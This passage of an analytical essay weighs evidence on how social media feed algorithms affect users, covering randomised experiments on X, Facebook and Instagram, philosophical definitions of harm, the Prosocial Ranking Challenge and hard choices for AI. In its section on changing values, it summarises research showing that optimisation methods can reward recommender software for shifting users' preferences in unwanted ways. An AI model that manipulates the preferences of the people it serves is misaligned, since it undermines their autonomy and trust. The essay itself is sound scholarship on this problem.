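What counts as a loss depends on which feed the app already uses, so someone who counts losses double would advise against switching from either one. Suppose the app uses feed B and considers switching to feed A. Sixty people would lose 2 points each, which counts as 240 after doubling, and 40 people would gain 3 points each, which counts as 120, so the switch looks bad. If the app already uses feed A, switching to feed B would take 3 points from each of 40 people, which also counts as 240, and give 2 points to each of 60, which counts as 120, so that switch looks equally bad.

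But a recommender system doesn't have to give everyone the same feed. If the app gave feed B to the 60 people who benefit from it and feed A to everyone else, the total would rise from 100 to 220 and nobody would be worse off than without a feed. People with any of the three views would prefer this, and nobody would lose from the switch, whether everyone had feed A or feed B before.

To do this, a company has to know which group each user belongs to. Facebook's researchers told the Journal that they struggled to determine who was at greatest risk. Inferring risk from behaviour raises the same privacy problem as inferring who is bereaved, so asking users is again less intrusive. According to a heading in "Hard Life Moments", most users wished that Instagram had given them better control over what they saw. A girl can ask for fewer posts about bodies without telling anyone why.

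## What X's feed algorithm does, and compared with what

A girl who blames Instagram for a bad month has to guess how the month would have gone without it. A randomised experiment uses a comparison group instead of a guess, but the researchers still have to choose what that group sees. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the effects depended on which feed people had used before.

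X offered both feeds as tabs, so the researchers did not need its permission to compare them. "For You" was the ranked feed, and "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The researchers used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person a tab and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they had kept to their tab always or most of the time.

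Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. About half of each group kept their feed and the rest switched. The experiment could therefore separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

| After seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Algorithm turned on | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithm turned off |
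|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It made them about 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It also raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Only 1,206 people took part in this half of the experiment, so these estimates are rough. The true effect on either opinion could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to 9 or 10.

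Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. This half of the experiment had 3,759 participants, about three times as many as the other, so an equally large shift in the opposite direction should have shown up. Neither switch affected well-being, party identification or affective polarization. However, another experiment, which moved hostile partisan posts up or down X's feed, did change affective polarization.

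A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each tab, and the language model Llama 3 classified them.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

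The algorithm's political tilt was small. Both feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm changed the mix of account types much more than the political balance, cutting posts from news organisations by more than half. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), which examined the platform during the 2022 midterm elections, also found only a small rightward skew in the recommendations and a large influence from the accounts users followed.

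Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry largely through the accounts people follow. People who turned the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. If they had then looked at their "Following" tab, 60% more of the posts there would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting. People who turned the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed, some of which the algorithm had presumably led them to, so it still influenced their chronological feed.

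The University of St. Gallen's press summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), states that this explains the asymmetry, while the paper says only that it helps to explain it. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers did not directly observe whether the new opinions would last. People who had chosen the chronological feed might also differ from everyone else in ways the survey missed. For example, someone who wants control over what they read may react differently when an algorithm takes over. The researchers found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that they can't rule out differences in personality.

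The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. Since 2023, X has also adopted a newer prediction model and newer weights for the feed. Tucker and Allen warn in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings about it. The experiment is good evidence that a feed algorithm can move political opinions, but weaker evidence about what X's algorithm does now.

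### The same comparison on Facebook and Instagram

An earlier and better-known experiment found no such effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The researchers had expected this to reduce both disagreement on issues and affective polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

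People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. The X experiment suggests that the algorithm could still have had political influence, although many readers concluded that it had none. The 2020 researchers only turned the algorithm off, and turning it off had no detected effect on political attitudes on X either.

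A second problem is that Facebook's algorithm was not in its normal state during the experiment, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* From about the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit untrustworthy news about the election, according to University College Dublin, where the letter's senior author works. The changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, and Meta went back to its previous ranking practice in March 2021. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, the university notes, so the changes were in force for more than half of it.

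These changes affected the control group, which was still using the algorithm. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed partly with Facebook's usual algorithm and partly with an unusually cautious emergency version. As an invented example, suppose 10% of posts are untrustworthy in a chronological feed, 12% under the usual algorithm and 8% under the emergency version. The chronological feed would look 2 points better than the usual algorithm but 2 points worse than the emergency version.

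Science's editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024), responded with the editorial *Context matters in social media*. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial warned that Meta's emergency efforts may have influenced the paper's conclusions. Jackson (2024) argues in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the public should know more about what Meta changed.

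The letter is a serious objection to any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It is a weaker objection to the finding on political attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what users saw, not what they believed, and showing users more misinformation might or might not have changed their minds. The X experiment also found no effect from turning the algorithm off, and no one has reported similar emergency changes during that experiment.

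People often say that feed algorithms "amplify" content, a claim that is meaningful only in comparison with another feed. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust* reports that many people who use the term "algorithmic amplification" agree it is imprecise. Gauthier and colleagues write that X's algorithm "demotes" news organisations, which is true relative to the chronological feed. But a news organisation may post fifty times a day and a friend twice a week, so a chronological feed gives the news organisation far more space. Compared with a feed that gave every followed account equal space, the algorithm might be promoting news organisations.

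### A definition of harm

Whether X's algorithm harms its users raises the same problem. Philosophers' most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that software could use. When there is a limited number of possible outcomes, it says:

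h(a, x, y; M) = sum over every y* of P(Y_ā = y*, given a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

| Symbol | Meaning | For a user of X |
|---|---|---|
| h | The amount of harm | How much the feed harmed this user |
| a | The action taken | Showing the algorithmic feed |
| ā | The default action, used as the baseline | Showing a chronological feed, for instance |
| x | The context, which the action does not affect | The user's age and country |
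| y | What actually happened | The user's summer with the algorithm |
| y* | Something that could have happened under the default | One possible summer without it |
| Y_ā | The outcome under the default, whatever it would have been | The summer without it |
| P | Probability, given everything known about what did happen | How likely each possible summer is |
| M | A causal model, which specifies what affects what | Assumptions about how feeds affect people |
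| U | Utility, or how well the person fares | A well-being score |

For each outcome that might have happened under the default, the formula calculates how much better off the person would have been. The "max" replaces negative values with zero, because a person who would have been worse off under the default was not harmed. The formula then averages the results, weighting each by its probability. A matching formula for benefit reverses the subtraction.

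Suppose a user's well-being is 6 with the algorithmic feed, and would certainly have been 7 with a chronological feed and 5 without an account.

| Default | Score under the default | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| No account | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Algorithmic feed | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The user's life is the same in each row, and all the facts are known. Whether X has harmed the user, benefited the user or done neither depends on the default used for comparison.

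Richens and colleagues developed the formula because averages can hide harm. For example, a certain disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. The first drug kills nobody, but the second kills 20% of the half who would have recovered without treatment, or 10% of all patients. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for the first drug and 0.1 for the second.

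A designer who cares especially about avoiding harm can subtract λ × h from utility, where λ ("lambda") is the degree of harm aversion. Setting λ to 1 counts every loss twice, as in the earlier example of two Instagram feeds. The default in that example was the feed the app already used.

Experiments usually can't measure h directly, because each person is observed under only one condition. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) explain in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* that data do not determine this kind of harm without further assumptions. The X experiment has the same limitation. In the chronological group, 19.6% found the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who turned the algorithm on. These percentages would result if the algorithm moved 5.6% of people towards that view and nobody away from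 it, but also if it moved 25.2% towards it and 19.6% away.

The second possibility is far-fetched, but something between the two is plausible. One user might turn against the investigations after reading an activist's posts, while another might start to support the investigations because they find the same posts so crude. To get a single number, a researcher could assume that the algorithm never pushed anyone to the left. Straitouri and colleagues make this type of assumption for a different problem and call it natural but unverifiable.

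### Harm that would have happened anyway

Pre-emption is a standard philosophical objection to the counterfactual account. In an example from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body, which would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems absurd.

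Feeds could easily produce such cases. Suppose X's algorithm lowers a user's well-being from 7 to 6. If X had shown a chronological feed instead, the user would have got bored and opened another app, whose algorithm would also have lowered their well-being to 6. On the simple version of the account, X did no harm. The other app's owner could use the same excuse if the user had gone there first. Switching apps like this is realistic, since the people who were paid to give up Instagram also turned to other apps.

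Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, answer the objection with a more careful definition of causation. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test the second condition, one imagines the alternative while holding some actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the heart attack is removed and the cannonball still does not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Since being alive is a reasonable default, the heart attack also harmed him. Similarly, the other app did not lower the user's well-being. If X's algorithm is removed and the other app still does not lower the user's well-being, the user scores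 7, so X harmed the user if the default level is 7.

Richens and colleagues solve the problem differently, by letting the analyst ignore some of the routes by which an action has its effects. An analyst who wants to know what X itself did to the user can leave out the route through the other app. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom, because the theory doesn't specify which routes to leave out.

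Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition implies harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. But the first sharpshooter did not fire. If we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, whereas most people would say that only the sharpshooter who shot him did.

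Neither definition gets every case right, but both can explain how X might harm someone who would have fared no better elsewhere. How much the alternatives matter depends on why someone is asking. A regulator deciding whether to make X change its feed needs to know the total effect of the change. If users would just move to an equally bad app, changing X alone would achieve little, and the regulator might conclude that a rule should cover every app. A user who wants to know whether X wronged them should not accept the excuse that another company would have done the same. If several companies could all use that excuse, none of them would be responsible for harm that they were all ready to cause.

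### What could justify a default?

Neither Beckers and colleagues nor Richens and colleagues give a general rule for choosing a default, but their examples suggest that it often depends on what people are entitled to expect. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, he has merely failed to benefit Robin. If Robin has been his caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, keeping them looks more like harm. Similarly, not tipping a waiter is harmful in the United States, where waiters' income depends on tips and they have reason to expect them, but not in much of Europe.

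Users' expectations are a poor baseline for judging a feed, because the companies that run feeds help to create those expectations. Most participants in the X experiment were already using the algorithmic feed. If that feed were treated as the default because it was familiar, nothing in X's usual ranking could count as harm, as the last row of the example shows. A company could also make its feed slightly worse every year. Each year's feed would be only slightly harmful compared with the previous year's, and would then become the default for judging the next.

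Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug. If harm is defined by comparison with a default action, and the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor caused no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this a defect of the definition. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is comparing it with no drug. The comparison with the guidelines is useful for judging whether the doctor was negligent, and the comparison with no drug is useful for judging what the drug did.

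Much of the disagreement about feeds disappears if people say which decision they are judging. Someone deciding whether to open an account should compare using X with not using it. X's engineers, deciding whether to change the weight of a reply, should compare the new ranking with the current one. A regulator considering whether to make the chronological "Following" tab the default should compare it with the algorithmic tab, as Gauthier and colleagues did. In the invented example, the user should join X, and the regulator should still prefer the chronological tab.

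This approach works less well for complaints about the past. A user who says that X harmed them is implicitly claiming that X owed them something better, not choosing between two feeds. The chronological feed is a plausible standard for that claim, because X had already built it and could have shown it to everyone. But a company doesn't owe its users a feed just because it can offer one, and X might reply that users who disliked the algorithm could have switched to the chronological feed.

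People can also disagree about which alternatives existed. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more. Bob compares it with a third option, warning him in time to swerve. Similarly, a critic could compare both of X's tabs with a feed ranked by what users say they want. The more good alternatives a critic includes, the easier it is to call the existing feed harmful. A critic should therefore be able to show that somebody could have built the alternative at a reasonable cost.

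### Is a change of opinion a harm?

The formula requires a measure of how well each person fares, but the X experiment mainly found changes in what people thought and detected no change in their well-being. Someone who comes to worry more about immigration is not obviously worse off for it. If the shift was bad, that may be because it harmed other people through votes and policies, or because of how it came about.

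People can test their verdict on the algorithm by imagining the opposite shift. Turning it on might have made users 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Democrats consider important, and 5.5 points less likely to object to the investigations into Trump. Someone who finds the actual result alarming but would find the opposite encouraging is judging the opinions rather than the algorithm. So is someone who defends X now but would have demanded an inquiry into the opposite result.

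Treating the two shifts differently can still be reasonable. It would clearly be worse for a feed to convince people of the wrong election date than the right one. The opinions in the X experiment are harder to judge. Views on the investigations depend partly on evidence and law, but no fact settles how much inflation should matter compared with climate change. A critic who thinks people moved in the wrong direction has to argue for that political view, because the experiment's results can't establish it.

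A critic who objects to both shifts must be objecting to the influence itself. But people influence each other's politics all the time, and much of this is welcome. An acquaintance might change your mind by pointing out a drawback you had overlooked in some policy, which gives you a reason you can examine and reject. A feed changes minds largely by affecting which reasons people come across.

Suppose a friend sends you five honest, very negative reviews of a restaurant, and you decide not to go. If you then learn that the restaurant has 200 reviews and your friend picked the five worst, you should reconsider. You can still trust each review, but because of how your friend selected them, they don't tell you much about the restaurant.

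This suggests asking whether a user would keep their new opinion after learning how the feed had chosen the posts. X's algorithm largely picks posts that people are likely to react to, which has little to do with how good their arguments are. But the political selection was much milder than in the restaurant example. Conservative posts made up about 34% of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 31% in the chronological one. Few people would change their minds about Ukraine if they learned that. They might be more troubled to learn that the algorithm had replaced over half of the posts from news organisations, mostly with entertainment and activism.

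A newspaper with a strong political line may select stories far more heavily than X selects posts. But its readers usually know the line, and critics can examine the front page because every buyer gets the same one. On X, each user gets a different selection, and in 2023 researchers needed a browser extension to find out which way it leaned. The secrecy and scale of this influence are better grounds for complaint than the size of the shift, and they would apply equally if the feed had moved people to the left.

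### When the feed changes the judge

A feed that changes which issues people care about may also change what they want from a feed. The discussion so far and the formula both assume that the user's values stay the same. The formula does so by using the same U to measure both the actual outcome and the alternative.

Suppose someone joins X wanting to stay calm and reasonably well informed. By those values, the chronological feed scores 7 and the algorithmic feed 6. After seven weeks with the algorithmic feed, they have come to enjoy political arguments and find the chronological feed dull.

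| Values used to judge | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had before | 7 | 6 |
| Those the user has after seven weeks with the algorithm | 5 | 8 |

Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm did 1 point of harm judged by the user's earlier values and 3 points of good judged by their later ones. If the user had stayed on the chronological feed and kept their earlier values, they would still prefer that feed. The user would therefore approve of whichever feed they had used, so a survey at the end of the seven weeks could not show which was better.

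The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses an extreme version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you have the chance to become a vampire. You can't know beforehand what it is like, and all your friends who have done it say they would never go back. But they are judging by a vampire's values, which you don't have yet. Paul thinks becoming a parent is similar in this respect, and that people can't make such a choice by imagining how much they would enjoy each life. They can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

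That answer doesn't apply well to a feed. Paul's chooser knows that the choice could transform them, while most people who open X are looking for news or jokes and have not agreed to be changed. The changes in the X experiment were also much smaller than those that come with becoming a parent, since people kept the same party and reported the same well-being.

Judging by users' earlier values would protect them from a system that manipulates them, but it would also count against much of education. A student who takes a music course to meet a requirement and ends up loving opera has changed in a way they did not want beforehand and might even have found embarrassing. Judging by the later values allows for this kind of change, but it also rewards a system for making people easy to please. If a recommender can't find enough posts that suit a user's tastes, it could raise its score by making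 those tastes simpler.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most methods for making software serve people's preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed. The paper shows that if preferences can change, these methods may reward the software for changing them in ways people would not want. It then compares eight definitions of the software's goal. One is to satisfy the person's initial preferences, and another is to influence people only in ways they would accept at every stage, before and after their preferences change. All eight either permitted influence that seems undesirable or were so cautious that they ruled out too much that seems fine.

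An earlier paper by Carroll and others, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposed comparing a user's new preferences with those they would have developed without the system's interference. In simulations, a recommender that kept users' preferences close to this baseline avoided manipulating them and still kept them engaged. The proposal allows for people to change, but it again requires choosing a default, because without X a person's tastes would still have changed under the influence of friends, television and other apps, some of which have their own algorithms.

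The algorithm's effect on a user is easier to judge when the user's values have changed only slightly, because most of them remain intact. Someone whose political priorities have moved a little probably still wants true information, enough sleep and time with friends. If the algorithm does worse on these, the user's earlier and later selves can agree that it was bad for them, even if they differ on immigration. When the two selves disagree, the reason for the change matters. A user who changed their mind after learning something can usually say what they learned, and the earlier self might have accepted it as a reason.

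Even then, an outsider may be unable to tell whether people have learned something or their tastes have changed. In the 2018 experiment, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook asked for less money to stay off it for another four. They may have learned that they had overestimated how much they would miss it, in which case the lower price is the better guide to its value. Or the month away may have made them care less about Facebook, in which case the lower price is a poor guide to what it had been worth to them before.

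## A feed that reduced hostility and worsened users' experience

The X experiment compared two feeds the company already offered, whereas *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five feeds that researchers had designed to be better for society. The new feeds slightly reduced affective polarization, but people who used them reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Two people could accept both measurements and still disagree about whether the feeds were an improvement.

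The researchers recruited American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and asked them to install a browser extension. Whenever someone opened one of the sites, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the presidential election. A little over a quarter of them formed a control group and kept the platforms' own ranking.

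### Five ways to rank a feed

Three of the methods came from a competition judged by academics. The team chose the two "Uprank" methods itself. Both use classifiers from Google Jigsaw, which helped pay for testing the two methods.

| Method | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved constructive ones up and hostile ones down |
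| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties |
| Add News | Added news from reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The Uprank methods relied on classifiers trained on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. Uprank Bridging scored each post by averaging six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The version that also demoted hostile posts used this formula:

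score = constructive average − ½ × divisive average − ½ × toxic average

The divisive average covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined category of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxic average covers insults, threats, attacks on identity and general toxicity. The team had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance classifier after finding that it mostly detected long comments.

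Diverse Approval used GPT-4o mini to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post. A post needed at least a 3 for both, and the lower score determined its priority. A post that both would find tolerable therefore took priority over one that Democrats would love and Republicans would dislike. The team did not systematically validate these scores.

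For Challenging Stereotypes, the larger GPT-4o looked for posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. It also screened out outrage bait and conspiracy theories. Add News took posts from 95 outlets and matched them to topics in the user's earlier feed. Half the posts came from moderate outlets, and a quarter each came from the left and the right.

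### What changed

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. The researchers combined the gaps between each person's answers about their own party and the other party into an index of affective polarization.

The researchers measured experience by asking users four questions about each platform: whether, in the past two weeks, they had connected meaningfully with others there, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

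| Method | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| All five pooled | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The pooled fall in polarization would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. It can also sound much larger. The gap in warmth between the two parties was about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5, and because it has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, the researchers equate the change with undoing two and a half years of polarization. (The 1.5-degree figure on its own misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

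The evidence that experience got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The study tested ten main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to change by chance. Going by the published standard errors, of these two results, only the one on experience would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for ten tests. Still, the reduction in polarization is probably real, because all five methods pointed towards it and an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a drop of 2.1 degrees.

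The paper reports that, averaged across all five methods, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. However, these figures are almost identical to the supplement's figures for the two Uprank methods alone. A simple average of all five gives smaller changes in the same directions, with 17 seconds less on Facebook, 7 less on Reddit and 8 more on X. Diverse Approval, however, cut use of X by half a minute a day.

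The researchers detected no change in well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the three sites. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect of changing a whole feed could be larger. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was about equal across the methods and the control group, so it probably didn't cause the differences between them, but the people who stayed may not resemble those who left. Each person had only one of the methods, so the pooled averages don't describe a feed that any participant saw.

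### How the weights decide the verdict

Suppose a platform has to decide whether to adopt one of these feeds and cares only about polarization and experience. It could combine the two in an index:

index = w × fall in polarization − (1 − w) × worsening of experience

Here w is polarization's share of the total weight. A positive result means the new feed is better than the old one. The table gives the index in thousandths of a standard deviation.

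| Method | w = 30% | w = 50% | w = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −13.0 | −5.0 | +3.0 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | +1.4 | +13.0 | +24.6 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −38.8 | −22.0 | −5.2 |
| Diverse Approval | −3.7 | +0.5 | +4.7 |
| Add News | −34.4 | −12.0 | +10.4 |
| All five pooled | −18.5 | −5.5 | +7.5 |

The pooled result is a change for the worse with equal weights, but a change for the better if polarization gets 70% of the weight. It switches from worse to better when polarization's weight reaches about 58%, and there is no basis in the data for choosing 60% over 55%.

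Some comparisons hardly depend on the weights. Add News and Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by about the same amount, but Add News worsened experience about four times as much. If these estimates are right, almost anyone who cares about both outcomes should prefer Downrank Toxic. (The estimates are rough, and a second experiment could easily change the order.)

Even with equal weights, how much each outcome counts depends on the units. The index measures each outcome in standard deviations, so a given change counts for less if people's answers vary more. If users' experiences had varied twice as widely, the same deterioration would have counted half as much, even though no user would have been better off.

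The platform would also have to decide whether a lower experience score always means a worse feed. Someone who reads about a war may say that they saw something that affected them negatively and still be glad they read it. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and views that contradict people's preconceptions can be unpleasant. They also suggest that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued. The paper reports only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether people found more to upset them or less to enjoy.

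### Is there a correct weight?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that many conflicts of this kind have no single right solution. His value pluralism holds that basic values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty are all genuinely good, that none reduces to another, and that they sometimes conflict. This differs from relativism, which holds that values depend on a person's culture or opinions. For Berlin, someone who gives up some liberty for equality still loses something, even if the choice is reasonable.

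Many pluralists also think that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this to content moderation software, which has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Engineers usually give each value a weight and add up the results. Spizzirri argues that no correct weights exist, and that choosing some anyway arbitrarily suppresses the conflict between the values.

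This goes too far if it means that every set of weights is as good as any other. A feed that prevented a civil war but made jokes slightly duller would obviously be better, even though peace and humour are very different goods, so weights that favoured the jokes would be a mistake. Choices between incommensurable values are therefore not always hard. They become hard when reasonable weights lead to different conclusions, as they might about the pooled result.

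### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have an argument that in some hard choices, neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. Imagine a platform's ordinary feed and a calmer one that its users enjoy somewhat less. The argument has four premises:

1. Neither feed is better than the other, all things considered.
2. An ordinary feed that loads a tenth of a second faster is better than the ordinary feed.
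3. The faster ordinary feed is not better than the calmer feed.
4. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

If the two feeds were equally good, premises 2 and 4 would imply that the faster one is better than the calmer one. This would contradict premise 3, so the feeds are not equally good. Neither is better, by premise 1, so none of the three usual comparisons (better, worse or equal) holds.

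Premise 2 is hard to deny, and premise 4 seems to follow from what "equally good" means. If two suitcases weigh exactly the same, adding a sock to one makes it heavier than the other. Premises 1 and 3 are more controversial. In their favour, somebody who has thought carefully about both feeds and can't rank them probably still couldn't if one loaded slightly faster.

The obvious reply is that one feed may be better even though nobody can tell which. Suppose you have two large jars of mixed coins and can't tell which is worth more. Adding a penny to one of them doesn't help you decide, but either one jar is worth more or they are worth the same.

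Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, the choice would still seem hard. This removes uncertainty about the consequences, but he could still be unsure how much each one matters. Anyone who rejects the argument on this ground has to believe that there is a correct weight, which perhaps nobody could ever discover. On this view, giving polarization a weight of 57% in the invented index could be wrong, while 59% is right.

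The philosopher John Broome has developed a different reply, that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and more facts about their hair wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether the calmer feed is better. Premise 1 would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and the argument would not show that all three comparisons fail.

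Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects both replies. She thinks options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity, where they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence (2021)* quotes her description of such options as "in the same neighborhood of value" while "very different in kind".

To show that such options are comparable, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a dreadful imaginary painter. Chang then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, and concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with him too. But arguments from many small steps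 can mislead. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but doing so repeatedly eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap.

Chang distinguishes parity from vagueness because in a borderline case of baldness, one can simply decide to call the man bald and lose nothing, whereas Sartre's student could not adequately make his choice by flipping a coin. Wang agrees about the student but not about every hard choice, since a coin seems fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

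### Should a machine stop and ask?

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that current AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, so they force an answer when they should recognise a hard choice. When her interviewer suggested that this would matter only in the hard cases, Chang disagreed and compared such a system to well-meaning parents with a fixed idea of what their child should become.

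Wang quotes her proposal that "in hard choices, a machine should halt its processing and await human input", and agrees that current systems can't recognise these choices. A formula with fixed weights, like the index above, always produces a ranking or an exact tie. An engineer could instead have the software list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but that list would include the feed with better jokes and a civil war, so the software still couldn't identify which choices were hard.

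But Wang objects to Chang's remedy. A self-driving car can't return the wheel to its driver whenever safety conflicts with comfort. People have also used ordinary software for decades without requiring it to recognise hard choices. Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means either, and a chatbot can already say that a choice is hard and explain why. (Wang doubts that the chatbot is thereby facing the choice itself.)

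Wang's alternative is to give the software several reasonable sets of weights and let it act only if they all lead to the same decision. In the invented index, for example, with polarization weighted at 30%, 50% and 70%, the software would approve Downrank Toxic, reject Challenging Stereotypes, and flag the other three methods as hard choices.

This helps show how much a conclusion depends on the weights, but someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the range were only 50% to 60%, the sets would all give the same result for any given method, and the software would flag none of the five as hard, purely because its designers had been more confident. The software also flags conflicts of values and poor measurements in the same way. Diverse Approval's effects, for example, were so small that they could both be zero.

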